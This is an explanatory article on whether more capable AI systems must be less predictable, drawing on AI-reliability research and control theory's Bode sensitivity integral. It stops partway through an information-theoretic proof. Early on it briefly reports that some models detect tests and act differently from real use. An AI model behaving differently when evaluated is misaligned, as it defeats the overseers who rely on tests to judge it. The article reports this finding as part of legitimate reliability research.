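# Is there a fundamental tradeoff between AI capability and behavioral predictability?

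## What capability and predictability mean, and what would count as a tradeoff

An AI system's capability is how well it does its tasks on average. Its predictability is how well someone can tell in advance what it will do or whether the result will be good. It is an open question whether increasing one must eventually reduce the other. One reason to ask comes from control theory, the mathematics of feedback devices such as thermostats and autopilots. A theorem there shows that a feedback loop which suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others, which is known as the waterbed effect. If a similar limit applies to machine learning, builders of more capable systems will have to accept less predictability, whatever methods they use. If there is no such limit, unpredictability is an engineering problem that further work may solve.

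The answer matters most to people deciding whether to deploy a system. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine an airline's customer-service agent (an AI program that takes actions as well as writing text) that gets the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice. This is a nuisance if a clerk checks every decision, but if nobody does, customers with identical cases get different treatment and the airline may end up in court. A 90% success rate can therefore be acceptable for an assistant whose work someone reviews, but unacceptable for a system that works alone if nobody knows which tasks it will fail.

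The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warns that even developers often find it difficult to predict how models will behave, and that benchmark results alone are a poor guide to usefulness or risk in the field, according to passages quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and change their behavior accordingly, according to the review's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A forecast based on such a model's test results may describe only how it behaves in tests.

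### Five meanings of predictability

People use "predictability" to mean knowing a system's exact next action, knowing the final outcome, getting the same result on a rerun, getting the same result after a trivial change to the input, or knowing beforehand which tasks the system will fail. A system can be predictable in one sense but not another, so a tradeoff that holds for one sense may not hold for the others.

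In chess, an observer can sometimes predict the outcome without being able to predict the moves. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, played moves that its own programmers could not foresee, yet they knew it would steer toward a win. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, argues that anyone who could name each move in advance could play those moves and be as strong as Deep Blue. The entry compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player, RandomBlue, that draws each move at random from the probabilities an observer would have assigned to Deep Blue's move in that position. The observer's forecasts for the two players are identical for each move but nearly opposite for the result of the game. A surprising move is probably a good one if Deep Blue plays it and a blunder if RandomBlue does.

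The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Belief in Intelligence* with the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. One reader replied that this is not strange, because every control system works that way. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, the room's temperature is easy to forecast. The times when the heating comes on are harder to forecast, because they vary with the weather and the number of people in the room to keep the temperature steady.

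The passenger can have this sort of confidence only if they know that the driver wants to reach the airport and can find the way. In chess, the limited range of possible actions also helps. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. An agent with an email account and a company credit card can act in many more ways, and its users may not have written down everything that would count as failure.

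Conversely, a system's failures can be hard to predict even when its every action is known in advance. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, the 2023 paper that supplies the formal definitions below, describes a classifier that gives every input the same label. Its output is always known, but predicting which inputs it will mislabel requires solving the original classification problem, because a constant label carries no information about the input.

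Getting the same result on a rerun is a separate property, and it depends on more than the AI system. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), a study of driving and navigation agents, ran one driving scenario five times with the same random seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, when the simulator's physics engine diverged, so someone who saw only the scores might have wrongly attributed the difference to the driving agent.

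Stability under small input changes means behaving the same way when a request varies in ways that shouldn't matter. For example, one customer asks a booking agent for a flight to NYC on Friday morning and gets it, while another asks to fly to New York City on "Friday AM" and gets the wrong flight. Rabanser and colleagues use this example to show how an agent can do well on a benchmark, where each request has only one wording, but badly with the public.

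The kind of predictability a deployer can use most directly is knowing beforehand where a system will fail. Repeatability helps with this but does not guarantee it. An agent that succeeds on the same 60% of tasks every time is easier to manage than one that has a 60% chance on each task, but only if someone can work out which new tasks resemble the ones it passes. Testers of self-driving cars, for example, usually assume that a car that passes a hard test will pass easier versions, and that a car that completes a maneuver from its starting point would also complete it from any point along the way. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call these properties rationality and determinacy, and report that most of the eight open autopilots they tested did not satisfy them. Passing a test in heavy traffic is therefore weak evidence that such an autopilot would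 pass the same test in light traffic.

### Validity and unpredictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) starts from validity, which is any measure of whether an outcome is good. A good outcome might be a correct answer, a safe arrival or a response that breaks no rule. In the simplest case, the validity v of one attempt is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Expected validity, V, is the average of v over the tasks, users and conditions that the system will meet. A car that completes 62.5% of its journeys safely has V = 0.625. Most AI research aims to raise V, and capability here means V.

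Unpredictability, Q, involves a second model. Before the system starts on a task, this predictor looks at a description x of the situation (the task, the system, the user) and states a probability p̂(x) that the attempt will succeed. It does not have to guess what the system will do, only whether the result will be valid. Once the result is in, a scoring rule measures how far off the forecast was. A common choice is the Brier score, (p̂(x) − v)², which is 0 for a confident correct forecast and 1 for a confident wrong one. It belongs to the "proper" scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best by stating the true probability. For a family F of predictors with a fixed budget of data, computing power or parameters,

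Q = the minimum, over all p̂ in F, of the average of (p̂(x) − v)².

In words, Q is the error left over when the best predictor in the family has done its best.

Measured predictability depends heavily on which family of predictors is used. The paper illustrates this with the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents search a simulated arena for rewards. A predictor that always forecast the most common result had a Brier score of 0.453 (lower is better). One that used the overall success rate scored 0.248, and one that used each agent's own success rate scored 0.176. Adding three features of the task (the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was in front of the agent or behind) brought the score to 0.154. Better predictors therefore cut the error by about two thirds without any change to the agents.

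If the family contained every computable function, a fully deterministic system would have Q = 0, since some function would reproduce its record of success and failure exactly. That function could still be practically impossible to find. If the outcome depends partly on chance, even the best predictor has some error that more computing power cannot remove. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is 0.7, and its average Brier score is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21. Statisticians call error that better knowledge could remove epistemic, and the error that would remain aleatory. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), a study based on interviews with crowdworkers, found that ordinary users draw a similar distinction when they describe AI systems.

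The claim that a system "cannot be predicted" is incomplete unless it specifies the predictor. A program with a year of logs may be able to predict a system that an unaided person cannot. For language models, *PredictaBoard* (2025) specifies "assessor" models as the predictors. They see the question but not the language model's answer, and estimate the chance that the answer will be right.

### Six cars that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys

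*Not a Number*, a 2022 paper by Burnell, Burden and colleagues on how researchers evaluate AI, introduced the standard illustration, which compares two self-driving cars with similar success rates. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other copes with any weather but occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. The success rates don't reflect this difference, though it would matter a good deal to a passenger.

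*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* extends this to six driving systems, cars A to F, which all have an expected validity of 62.5% but differ in how their failures are distributed across two features, road windingness and fog thickness. For car A, a logistic function (an S-shaped curve that turns a measurement into a probability) of windingness alone predicts success quite well. The same kind of function works for car B using fogginess. Predicting the success of cars C and D requires both features, so their Q is high for one-feature predictors and low for two-feature predictors. For cars E and F, even logistic functions of both features predict poorly. A more complex function might find a pattern in their failures, or there may be no pattern.

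If each journey either succeeds or fails, it is easy to work out how much Q can differ between the cars. A forecaster who knows only the average will say 0.625 every time and will have an average Brier score of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234. If a car's failures are pure chance, nobody can do better. If they follow a rule that the predictor can learn, Q falls to zero. Six cars with the same V can therefore have any Q between 0 and 0.234, so capability sets an upper limit on unpredictability but doesn't otherwise determine it.

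Real agents show the same spread. Burnell and colleagues examined 68 entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics on 99 simple retrieval tasks. Two of them, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close and badly otherwise, while Sparklemotion's successes and failures showed little pattern across reward sizes and distances. The researchers suggest that Juohmaru might be better to deploy. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes Sparklemotion as the more accurate of the two, so choosing Juohmaru would mean giving up some accuracy for predictability.

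### Perfect and useless systems

The calculation for the cars works for any success rate. As long as the family includes the forecaster who always states the average, Q cannot exceed V × (1 − V). That limit is 0 when V is 0 or 1, because a car that never arrives or always arrives is perfectly predictable, and it peaks at 0.25 when the system succeeds half the time. Q therefore cannot rise steadily with capability over the whole range, since the limit falls as V goes from 0.5 to 1.

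This can distort comparisons between systems. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which a small assessor forecast which data-formatting tasks four sizes of the language model GPT-3 would get right. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 68.9%, and the assessor's Brier score improved from 0.144 to 0.125. But the limit V × (1 − V) also fell, from 0.249 to 0.214, and the assessor's error was about 58% of the limit for both models. The largest model failed less often, but its failures were no easier to predict. A fair comparison needs systems of equal V or a correction for the limit.

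A system that never fails has no failures to predict, so improving capability could eventually solve the problem of predictability. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at 100% accuracy but argue that it has little relevance below that, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents master the old ones. This is a fair description of practice. But moving a system to harder tasks can raise Q without any change in the system, so evidence for a tradeoff has to hold the tasks fixed.

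With the tasks and the family of predictors fixed, each design is a point on a chart of V against Q. The capability–predictability frontier is the set of designs that no other design beats on one quantity without doing worse on the other. If Sparklemotion is more accurate and Juohmaru is more predictable, they could both lie on the frontier, provided the field contained no better agent. Any finite collection of designs has a frontier, though it may consist of a single design that is best at both. A frontier among today's systems is therefore informative only if it slopes, so that the most capable designs on it are less predictable than some others, and does not move when people invent new designs.

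### Four claims of rising strength

"There is a tradeoff" can mean several things, and the evidence for a modest version does little for an ambitious one.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Predictability improves more slowly than capability | Measurements of both over several generations of systems | Predictability catching up |
| Tradeoff in present methods | A technique in current use raises V and makes Q worse | Controlled comparisons that change only that technique | The same gain in V without the rise in Q |
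| Frontier for a class | No design of a stated kind can get past a certain curve | An argument that covers designs nobody has built | One design of that kind beyond the curve |
| Theorem for every design | Any system that does the task faces the limit, whatever its architecture | A proof from assumptions about the task and the world | An error in the proof, or assumptions that real systems do not meet |

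A lag is the easiest to show and the least like a tradeoff, because both capability and predictability improve. Rabanser and colleagues provide an example. They ran 15 language models, released over about two years, as agents on two benchmarks and scored them on consistency, robustness and the quality of their stated confidence. Accuracy rose quickly, and the combined reliability score rose a little. If greater capability had reduced reliability, the score should have fallen. The slow rise is just as consistent with developers having focused on things other than reliability.

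Testing for a tradeoff in present methods requires changing one setting while holding the others fixed. Comparing a company's new model with its old one is not enough, because the two differ in many ways. Sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a language model's choice of words, is one setting that can be tested this way. Output repeats more closely from run to run at a low temperature, but some tasks may need a higher one for the best accuracy. If V and Q both rose as the temperature changed, that would show a tradeoff for this technique, but not for every technique.

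Experiments of that kind cannot establish a frontier for a whole class, however many are run. If every image classifier trained so far falls below some curve, the curve may be a limit on all image classifiers or only on the ones people have tried. Deciding between these requires reasoning about classifiers nobody has trained.

A real analogue of the control theorem needs a conserved or bounded quantity, like the one in the waterbed effect that a designer can move between frequencies but cannot remove. It also needs stated assumptions, so that a reader can check whether a given system meets them, and a proof that covers every design that meets them. Even an apt analogy between feedback loops and neural networks has none of these until someone writes them down.

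Results of this form exist for AI. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer about an agent's decisions in a new environment from watching it in an old one. They assume that the agent picks the decision with the highest expected benefit under its internal model of cause and effect, and that this model is right about the effects of its decisions in the old environment. They bound the preference gap, which is the difference in the benefit the agent expects from two decisions. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one remains. Their theorem gives the exact condition for each and holds for any architecture.

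Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned the effects of both correctly. Its patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The AI could have either of two internal models that agree on everything the observer has seen. Under the first, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the second, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. From the old data, the observer can infer that treatment 1's advantage lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Because this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment, no matter how much longer they watch the AI in the old environment.

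This is a proved limit on prediction under explicit assumptions, but it is not a tradeoff. Competence enters only as an assumption, and the bound depends only on what the observer has seen in the old environment, so every agent that meets the assumptions there gets the same bound, however capable it is. An analogue of the waterbed effect would need an inequality containing both V and Q, in which raising V past some point would force Q to rise.

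## Bode's theorem on the limits of feedback

The waterbed effect follows from an equation that Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published in 1945 in a book on amplifiers. Isaac Horowitz interpreted it for control systems in the 1960s, and later researchers extended it to machines that are unstable without control. *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control* (Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin, 1997) recounts this history and groups Bode's result with Claude Shannon's theorem on how much information a communication channel can carry. An engineer who knows such a limit can rule out a goal before trying any design.

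### A feedback loop and its sensitivity

A car's cruise control is a feedback loop. A sensor measures the car's speed, and a controller adjusts the throttle to reduce the difference between that speed and the one the driver set. Engineers call the controlled system (here, the car) the plant. A disturbance is anything that pushes the plant away from its target, such as a hill or a gust of wind.

Long hills act on the car slowly and gusts act quickly. Engineers can treat any disturbance as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies and work out how the loop handles each wave separately. They usually give frequencies in radians per second (rad/s). One full cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s.

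Suppose a wave travels once around the loop, through the controller, the plant and the sensor. The trip changes its size and delays it. The loop function L records both changes as one complex number for each frequency. The controller subtracts what comes back, so if a disturbance on its own would cause a deviation d, the actual deviation e satisfies e = d − L·e. Solving for e gives

e = S·d, where S = 1/(1 + L).

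The sensitivity function, S, is the deviation with feedback divided by the deviation without it, as Åström (2020) shows in the lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals*. If L = 9 at some frequency, S is 0.1 and the loop removes nine tenths of the disturbance. But if the wave comes back half a cycle late, the correction has the wrong sign. With L = −0.5, S is 2 and the loop doubles the disturbance. If L = −1, S is infinite and the loop can oscillate with no disturbance. The peak value of |S|, written Ms, measures how close the loop comes to instability, because the shortest distance between L and −1 is 1/Ms.

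Åström also shows that S determines how much an error in the engineer's model of the plant matters. For small errors, the relative change in the loop's response to commands is S times the relative change in the plant. If the car's engine is 5% weaker than the model assumed, the response changes by about 0.5% at frequencies where |S| is 0.1, but by about 10% where |S| is 2. The theorem bears on predictability mainly because a forecast based on an imperfect model is good where |S| is small and poor where it is large.

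### A fixed total

An unstable plant diverges if left alone, like a broomstick balanced on a palm. A small deviation grows in proportion to e^(pt), where t is time and p, in the simplest case, is a positive number called the unstable pole. With p = 6 rad/s, a deviation doubles about every 0.12 seconds. If the plant also oscillates as it diverges, its poles are complex numbers and their real parts give the rate of growth. Bode's integral, in its extended form, is

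∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (the sum of the real parts of the unstable poles),

where S(jω) is the sensitivity at frequency ω. If L has no unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero.

The logarithm is negative where the loop suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. For a stable plant, the two areas cancel exactly. If a designer cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size over a band 1 rad/s wide, that creates an area of −ln 10, or about −2.3, which amplification at other frequencies must offset. If the amplification is spread evenly over a band 4 rad/s wide, disturbances there grow by a factor of 1.78. For an unstable plant, the amplification must exceed the suppression by an amount that depends only on how unstable the plant is.

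Gunter Stein, an engineer at Honeywell, gave a lecture on this result, *Respect the Unstable*, in Tampa in December 1989. In the published text, Stein (2003) calls the integral a conservation law and suggests calling the conserved quantity "dirt", because nobody wants it and a designer can only move it around. As a student, Stein had seen the equation for stable plants only once, in optional reading, and did not see the version for unstable plants until 1983.

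Hardware limits how widely a designer can spread the amplification. The integral runs over all frequencies, so in theory the amplification could be spread over an enormous range until it was negligible. In the example above, spreading it over 100 rad/s would reduce it to only 2.3%. But Stein points out that keeping it small and even requires L to follow a precise path across the whole range, and no real machine behaves that precisely at high frequencies. Metal bends, motors lag and computers take samples only so often. Stein calls the highest frequency at which the hardware still behaves as intended the available bandwidth. All the suppression and nearly all the amplification have to fit below it.

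For digital controllers, the range is finite even in theory. Emami-Naeini and de Roover derive the equivalent equation for loops that work in discrete time steps. Its integral stops at a frequency set by the sampling rate.

### Why causality forces the balance

A controller can correct a disturbance only after the disturbance has had some effect. A short lag hardly matters if the disturbance is slow, and the correction nearly cancels it, but if the disturbance is fast, the same lag may amount to half a cycle and the correction makes it worse. The designer can weaken the loop at high frequencies, but in a causal system (one that cannot respond to an input before receiving it) this adds lag. A loop whose strength falls with frequency ω as 1/ω delays waves by at least about a quarter of a cycle, and one whose strength falls as 1/ω² delays them by at least about half a cycle. Once the lag passes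 a quarter of a cycle, a weak correction adds to the disturbance.

This explains why there must be some amplification. In *Bode's Sensitivity Integral*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Frazzoli (2011) gives a short proof that it exactly balances the suppression. For a causal, stable loop, ln S extends smoothly from the line of real frequencies to the whole right half of the complex plane, so by Cauchy's theorem its integral around any closed path in that region is zero. Frazzoli's path runs along the frequency line and returns by a semicircle of radius R, on which ln S is almost equal to −L when R is large. If L shrinks as 1/R², the semicircle's contribution vanishes as R grows, because its length grows only as R. The integral along the frequency line must therefore be zero. An unstable pole p makes S zero at a point inside the path, where ln S is no longer smooth,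 which adds πp to the total.

The proof needs four assumptions:

- The loop is linear, so doubling an input doubles the response.
- It is time-invariant, so the same input has the same effect whenever it arrives.
- It is stable once the controller is running.
- L falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. Engineers usually express this as L having at least two more poles than zeros.

Most mechanical systems meet the last condition. Chen notes in *Principles of Feedback Design* that a motor typically takes a force as input and produces a velocity or a position. Going from force to position takes two integrations over time. Each integration weakens a wave in proportion to its frequency, and the motor's own lag weakens the wave further.

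If L falls off only as 1/ω, the total is lower. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) works through the example L = (s + 1)/s², where s stands for jω. The integral is −π/2, so suppression outweighs amplification. The loop still amplifies every disturbance above 1 rad/s, but by at most about 15%.

### The X-29

Stein's main example was the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that NASA and the US Air Force flew 374 times between 1984 and 1992. An aircraft is unstable in pitch if its lift acts ahead of its center of gravity, because when the nose tilts up, the lift increases and tilts it further. The designers accepted this instability because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down, which adds weight and works against the lift. They made the X-29 slightly unstable at supersonic speeds. At subsonic speeds the lift acted farther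 forward, which made the aircraft more unstable, and its unstable pole reached about 6 rad/s. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

Honeywell supplied the control hardware and software, and several teams designed control laws with advanced optimization methods. None could meet the military specification, and the teams argued for years about what the others were doing wrong. Stein showed that they could have predicted the difficulty with a few lines of calculation using Bode's integral. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, NASA, 2025) sets out the calculation and checks it against detailed models of the aircraft.

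The calculation starts with an idealized curve for |S|. The curve rises in proportion to frequency from zero to its peak Ms at the performance bandwidth Ω1, stays at Ms up to the available bandwidth Ωa, and equals 1 above that. The flat top keeps the peak as low as possible for a given area of amplification.

The integral of ln|S| up to Ω1 is Ω1(ln Ms − 1). From Ω1 to Ωa it is (Ωa − Ω1) ln Ms, and beyond Ωa it is zero. The sum is Ωa ln Ms − Ω1, which must equal πp. Therefore

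Ms = exp[(πp + Ω1)/Ωa].

For the X-29, Stein used p = 6, Ω1 = 3 and Ωa = 40 rad/s. The airframe's instability contributes 6π, or 18.85, and suppressing slow disturbances adds 3, so the instability accounts for about six sevenths of the total of 21.85. Dividing that total by 40 gives 0.546, and the exponential of 0.546 is 1.73. So even the best controller of this shape makes disturbances between 3 and 40 rad/s 73% larger.

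Military specifications express robustness as two margins. The gain margin is how much stronger or weaker the loop can become before it goes unstable, and the required margin was 6 decibels, a factor of two. The phase margin is how much extra lag the loop can tolerate, and the required margin was 45 degrees, an eighth of a cycle. A peak of 2.00 or less guarantees that the loop stays stable if its strength doubles, and a peak of 1.31 or less guarantees the 45-degree phase margin. The X-29's peak of 1.73 guarantees stability if the loop's strength doubles, but it guarantees a phase margin of only about 34 degrees.

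A loop's peak guarantees only a minimum phase margin, and the actual margin can be larger. Grauer's models include one flight condition with a peak of 1.8 and a phase margin of 45.0 degrees. Åström reaches a similar result for the X-29 by another method, but treats 36 degrees as the most that any controller could achieve, which is a stronger claim than the margin formula supports. Stein had better evidence that the X-29 would fall short of its specification. A realizable version of the idealized curve had a phase margin of 35 degrees, and measurements in flight matched it closely. The aircraft flew because the authorities relaxed the specification.

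### How firm is the available bandwidth?

The integral is exact, but the predicted peak depends heavily on Ωa, which is an estimate. Stein attributed the figure of 40 rad/s to the frequency at which a typical fighter's fuselage begins to bend and to the flight computer, which ran 80 times a second and could pass signals reliably up to 30 or 40 rad/s.

Grauer found that the constraint was the hydraulic actuators that move the X-29's control surfaces. These actuators began to lag at about 20 rad/s. The structure began to bend at about 70 rad/s, and the computer was fast enough even though it divided its cycles between pitch and the other axes, so neither explains the figure. In one model that Grauer examined closely, the available bandwidth was about 25 rad/s with the actuators and the basic controller. The sensor and the filters that keep the controller from exciting the structure reduced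 it to 16 rad/s, and a lead compensation filter, which partly offsets lag, raised it to 40.

Stein's number was therefore about right, but his reason for it was wrong. He had described available bandwidth as a property of the hardware that no control law could alter. On the X-29 it also depended on the control law, so the number does not reflect the hardware alone. The control law did change the bandwidth, but the integral was the same for all three versions of the loop. Grauer computed it as 9.5872, which is π times that model's unstable pole of 3.05 rad/s.

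Applying the formula to different estimates of Ωa, with p = 6 and Ω1 = 3, shows how much is at stake:

| Available bandwidth (rad/s) | Basis for the estimate | Lowest peak | Guaranteed margin for increased gain | Guaranteed phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Frequency at which the actuators begin to lag | 2.98 | 3.5 dB | 19° |
| 25 | Grauer's fit without sensor, filters or lead compensation | 2.40 | 4.7 dB | 24° |
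| 40 | Stein's figure, and Grauer's fit to the full loop | 1.73 | 7.5 dB | 34° |
| 70 | Frequency at which the structure begins to bend | 1.37 | 11.4 dB | 43° |

Even 70 rad/s would not quite guarantee 45 degrees, which takes about 82 rad/s. The correction therefore changes the exact peak but not the conclusion that the X-29 was a marginal design. An engineer who had only the actuator data at the start of the project would have chosen 20 rad/s and been too pessimistic. But Grauer's six models of the X-29, which cover three flight conditions with the main and backup control systems, had peaks of up to 2.7 and were on the whole less robust than Stein's curves suggested.

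Grauer then tried the method on the X-59, an aircraft that NASA and Lockheed Martin are developing to fly faster than sound without a loud boom. Its worst unstable pole is about 3.1 rad/s and its structure begins to bend at about 33 rad/s, both roughly half the X-29's figures. The penalty for instability depends on the ratio of p to Ωa, so it is about the same for both aircraft. The low bending frequency also ruled out the lead compensation that had helped the X-29.

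The formula gave poor estimates of individual values. With an available bandwidth of 25 rad/s, estimated from the actuators, it predicted more robustness than Grauer found in models of 203 flight conditions. The gain and phase margins that Grauer calculated directly from the models were still acceptable. Grauer concludes that Stein's method gives useful insight into the limits but is too imprecise for design, for which engineers should keep using detailed models and simulations.

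### Delay and the balancing stick

Lag in the actuators can make a correction arrive late. So can a pure delay, in which nothing happens for a fixed time, which is simpler to analyze and easy to try at home. In *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, Leong and Doyle (2016) study a person balancing a stick on a hand. The hand responds to the stick's tilt after a delay τ, most of which comes from vision.

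Leong and Doyle study errors in what the person sees, which pass through the loop according to the function T = 1 − S instead of S. They prove that, at the worst frequency, the loop multiplies these errors by at least e^(τp), whatever the brain does with the information. Åström gives the same lower bound for the peak of S. The product τp measures the delay relative to the time the stick takes to fall. In this formula, delay does no harm if the plant is stable, and does more harm the faster an unstable plant diverges.

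A shorter stick falls faster. Its pole p is roughly the square root of g/l, where g is the acceleration of gravity and l is the effective length, about two thirds of the actual length. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, which Leong and Doyle take as typical, the minimum amplification is about 2.6 for an effective length of 1 m and 6.7 for 0.25 m. These figures would be 1.9 and 3.6 with a delay of 0.2 seconds, and 4.9 and 24 with a delay of 0.5 seconds. Cutting the length to a quarter doubles p, and doubling p squares the amplification, which is why short sticks soon become impossible to balance.

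Balancing is also harder when a cap blocks the view of the upper part of the stick, because the person has to watch a lower point, which at some frequencies stays almost still while the stick swings. This multiplies the minimum amplification by a second factor. For a stick with an effective length of 1 m and a delay of 0.3 seconds, watching a point halfway up that length raises the minimum from 2.6 to about 16. Halving the length of the stick while watching its upper part raises it only to 3.9. Leong and Doyle suggest that readers check the ranking of these cases with an extendable pointer.

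Åström turns the bound into a rule: for robust balancing, τp should be below 0.33. With a reaction lag of 0.07 seconds, the pendulum should then be at least about half a meter long. With a camera system's delay of 0.02 seconds, it could be as short as 4 cm. The rule is a standard for comfortable control, not the limit of what is possible. With Leong and Doyle's much longer delay of 0.3 seconds, it would require a pendulum 9 m long, but people balance far shorter sticks.

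### When the assumptions fail

Real machines are never perfectly linear, which can make the limits on feedback more severe than the theorem implies. A control surface can move only so fast. When a large command drives it to its maximum speed, the surface can no longer follow the controller, and the available bandwidth shrinks. In Stein's simulations of the X-29, small commands produced an overshoot of about 100%, but the aircraft recovered. Once the commands were large enough to reach the speed limit, a slight further increase made the aircraft diverge.

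In February 1989, a prototype of the Saab Gripen fighter, which was also unstable, crashed on landing. The official findings were not yet out when Stein spoke, but press reports attributed the crash to control laws that became unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. The remedy was to redesign the control laws for a lower bandwidth. Bode's integral implies that a lower bandwidth leads to poorer suppression or a higher peak in ordinary flight.

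A failed assumption can also help the designer. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (Muramatsu, 2026) analyzes a controller for machines subject to nearly the same disturbance over and over, such as a motor whose torque ripples on every turn. The controller estimates the disturbance from the machine's motion, uses time delays of about one period to pick out the part that repeats, and subtracts it. In earlier controllers of this type, suppressing a wider band around each repeating frequency amplified disturbances at the frequencies in between.

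Muramatsu proves that the integral for the new controller is

−(πω_b/2) × tan(πρ/ω₀),

where ω₀ is the frequency of the repeating disturbance, ω_b is the cutoff of a filter in the controller, and ρ is how far the suppression extends on each side of a repeating frequency. With ω₀ = 1 and ω_b = 100 rad/s, the total is −51 for ρ = 0.1 and −157 for ρ = 0.25. Widening the suppressed bands thus lowers the total, and with suitable settings the sensitivity stays at or below 1 throughout the controller's working range.

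This does not contradict Bode's theorem. The time delays give L infinitely many poles, which the usual statement of the theorem does not cover, but the tradeoff disappears because L falls off only as 1/ω, as in Emami-Naeini and de Roover's example. The result also requires a stable plant whose effect the controller can safely invert. The lag around the loop must stay within a quarter of a cycle, so the designer sets ω_b far above the highest frequency to be suppressed. When Muramatsu set ω_b too low, the total remained negative but the loop amplified disturbances at some frequencies. On a real machine, any lag missing from the model would eventually make L fall off faster than 1/ω, and the tradeoff would return.

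### What moves the limit

A designer can change three quantities in Stein's formula. Making the airframe less unstable lowers p, accepting slower corrections lowers Ω1, and using faster hardware raises Ωa. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, but the X-29's was less than seven times. Even at a ratio of ten, the instability alone forces a peak of at least 1.37.

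A faster sensor helps where delay is the problem, and so does a better choice of what to measure. Seron and colleagues give the example of a pendulum balanced on a moving cart. In theory, one can calculate the pendulum's angle from the cart's position, but any method of doing so has a sensitivity peak of at least 40 decibels, a factor of 100. Measuring the angle directly is better than continuing to improve the calculation. Sometimes the design itself needs changing. Åström's example is a rear-steered motorcycle that nobody could ride, which the US Department of Transportation had commissioned in the hope that it would be safer.

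These remedies change the plant, the sensors or the demands on the loop. A cleverer controller can distribute the amplification better, as lead compensation did on the X-29, but it cannot reduce the total while the assumptions hold. It also does not increase the total unless it has unstable poles of its own. The theorem describes a tradeoff between performance at some frequencies and robustness at others. It contains no term for intelligence or average success across tasks, so it gives no reason to expect a more capable controller to be less predictable than a simple one on the same plant. A neural network controller is also generally nonlinear, so Bode's proof does not cover it without further work.

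## Whether the limits of feedback apply to learned systems

Since 2003, researchers have used information theory to prove limits related to Bode's without assuming that the controller is linear. These limits apply to any controller that cannot respond to a disturbance before it happens, including a trained network. They restrict how well a controller can perform, but they do not imply that a more capable controller is harder to predict.

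### From frequencies to entropy

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a continuous quantity, such as an aircraft's pitch error, the usual version is differential entropy, h. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, h = log₂(σ√(2πe)), where e is Euler's number. Halving σ therefore lowers h by one bit. The conditional entropy h(x | y) is the uncertainty about x that remains for someone who knows y. A signal's entropy rate is the average uncertainty that each new time step adds.

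*Nonlinear Extension of Bode's Integral Based on an Information-Theoretic Interpretation* (Zang and Iglesias, 2003) connects these quantities to the waterbed effect. For a linear discrete-time loop, Bode's integral corresponds to the difference between the entropy rate of the error and that of the disturbance. Amplification raises the entropy rate and suppression lowers it, so when the two cancel, feedback leaves the entropy rate unchanged. A related conference paper by Iglesias and Zang, *A Nonlinear Version of Bode's Sensitivity Integral*, shows that the difference is zero if the system without feedback is globally exponentially stable, meaning that its state decays exponentially from any starting point. Unlike a frequency response, this condition also applies to nonlinear systems.

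*Feedback Control in the Presence of Noisy Channels* (Martins and Dahleh, 2008) proves a conservation law under which causal feedback can rearrange the randomness that outside disturbances put into a loop but cannot reduce its differential entropy. If the plant is unstable, the error must also carry information about the plant's starting state, which adds to the error's entropy. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Discrete-Time Control and Filtering Limitations* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2023) concludes that a nonlinear controller does not necessarily improve the sensitivity tradeoff of a linear plant.

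### A floor under the error

Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, turned this reasoning into a limit on the size of the error. At time step k, a disturbance d_k arrives, the loop contributes a response z_k, and the error is their sum, e_k = d_k + z_k. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The response z_k depends only on errors from earlier steps.
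- The disturbances are independent of the loop's initial state, z₀.

The controller and the plant can otherwise be anything, and the disturbance can have any distribution. For the root-mean-square error, the theorem states

√(average of e_k²) ≥ 2^h(d_k | d₀, …, d_(k−1)) / √(2πe).

The right-hand side is the lower bound, and it depends only on how uncertain the current disturbance is given all the earlier ones. The proof has four steps.

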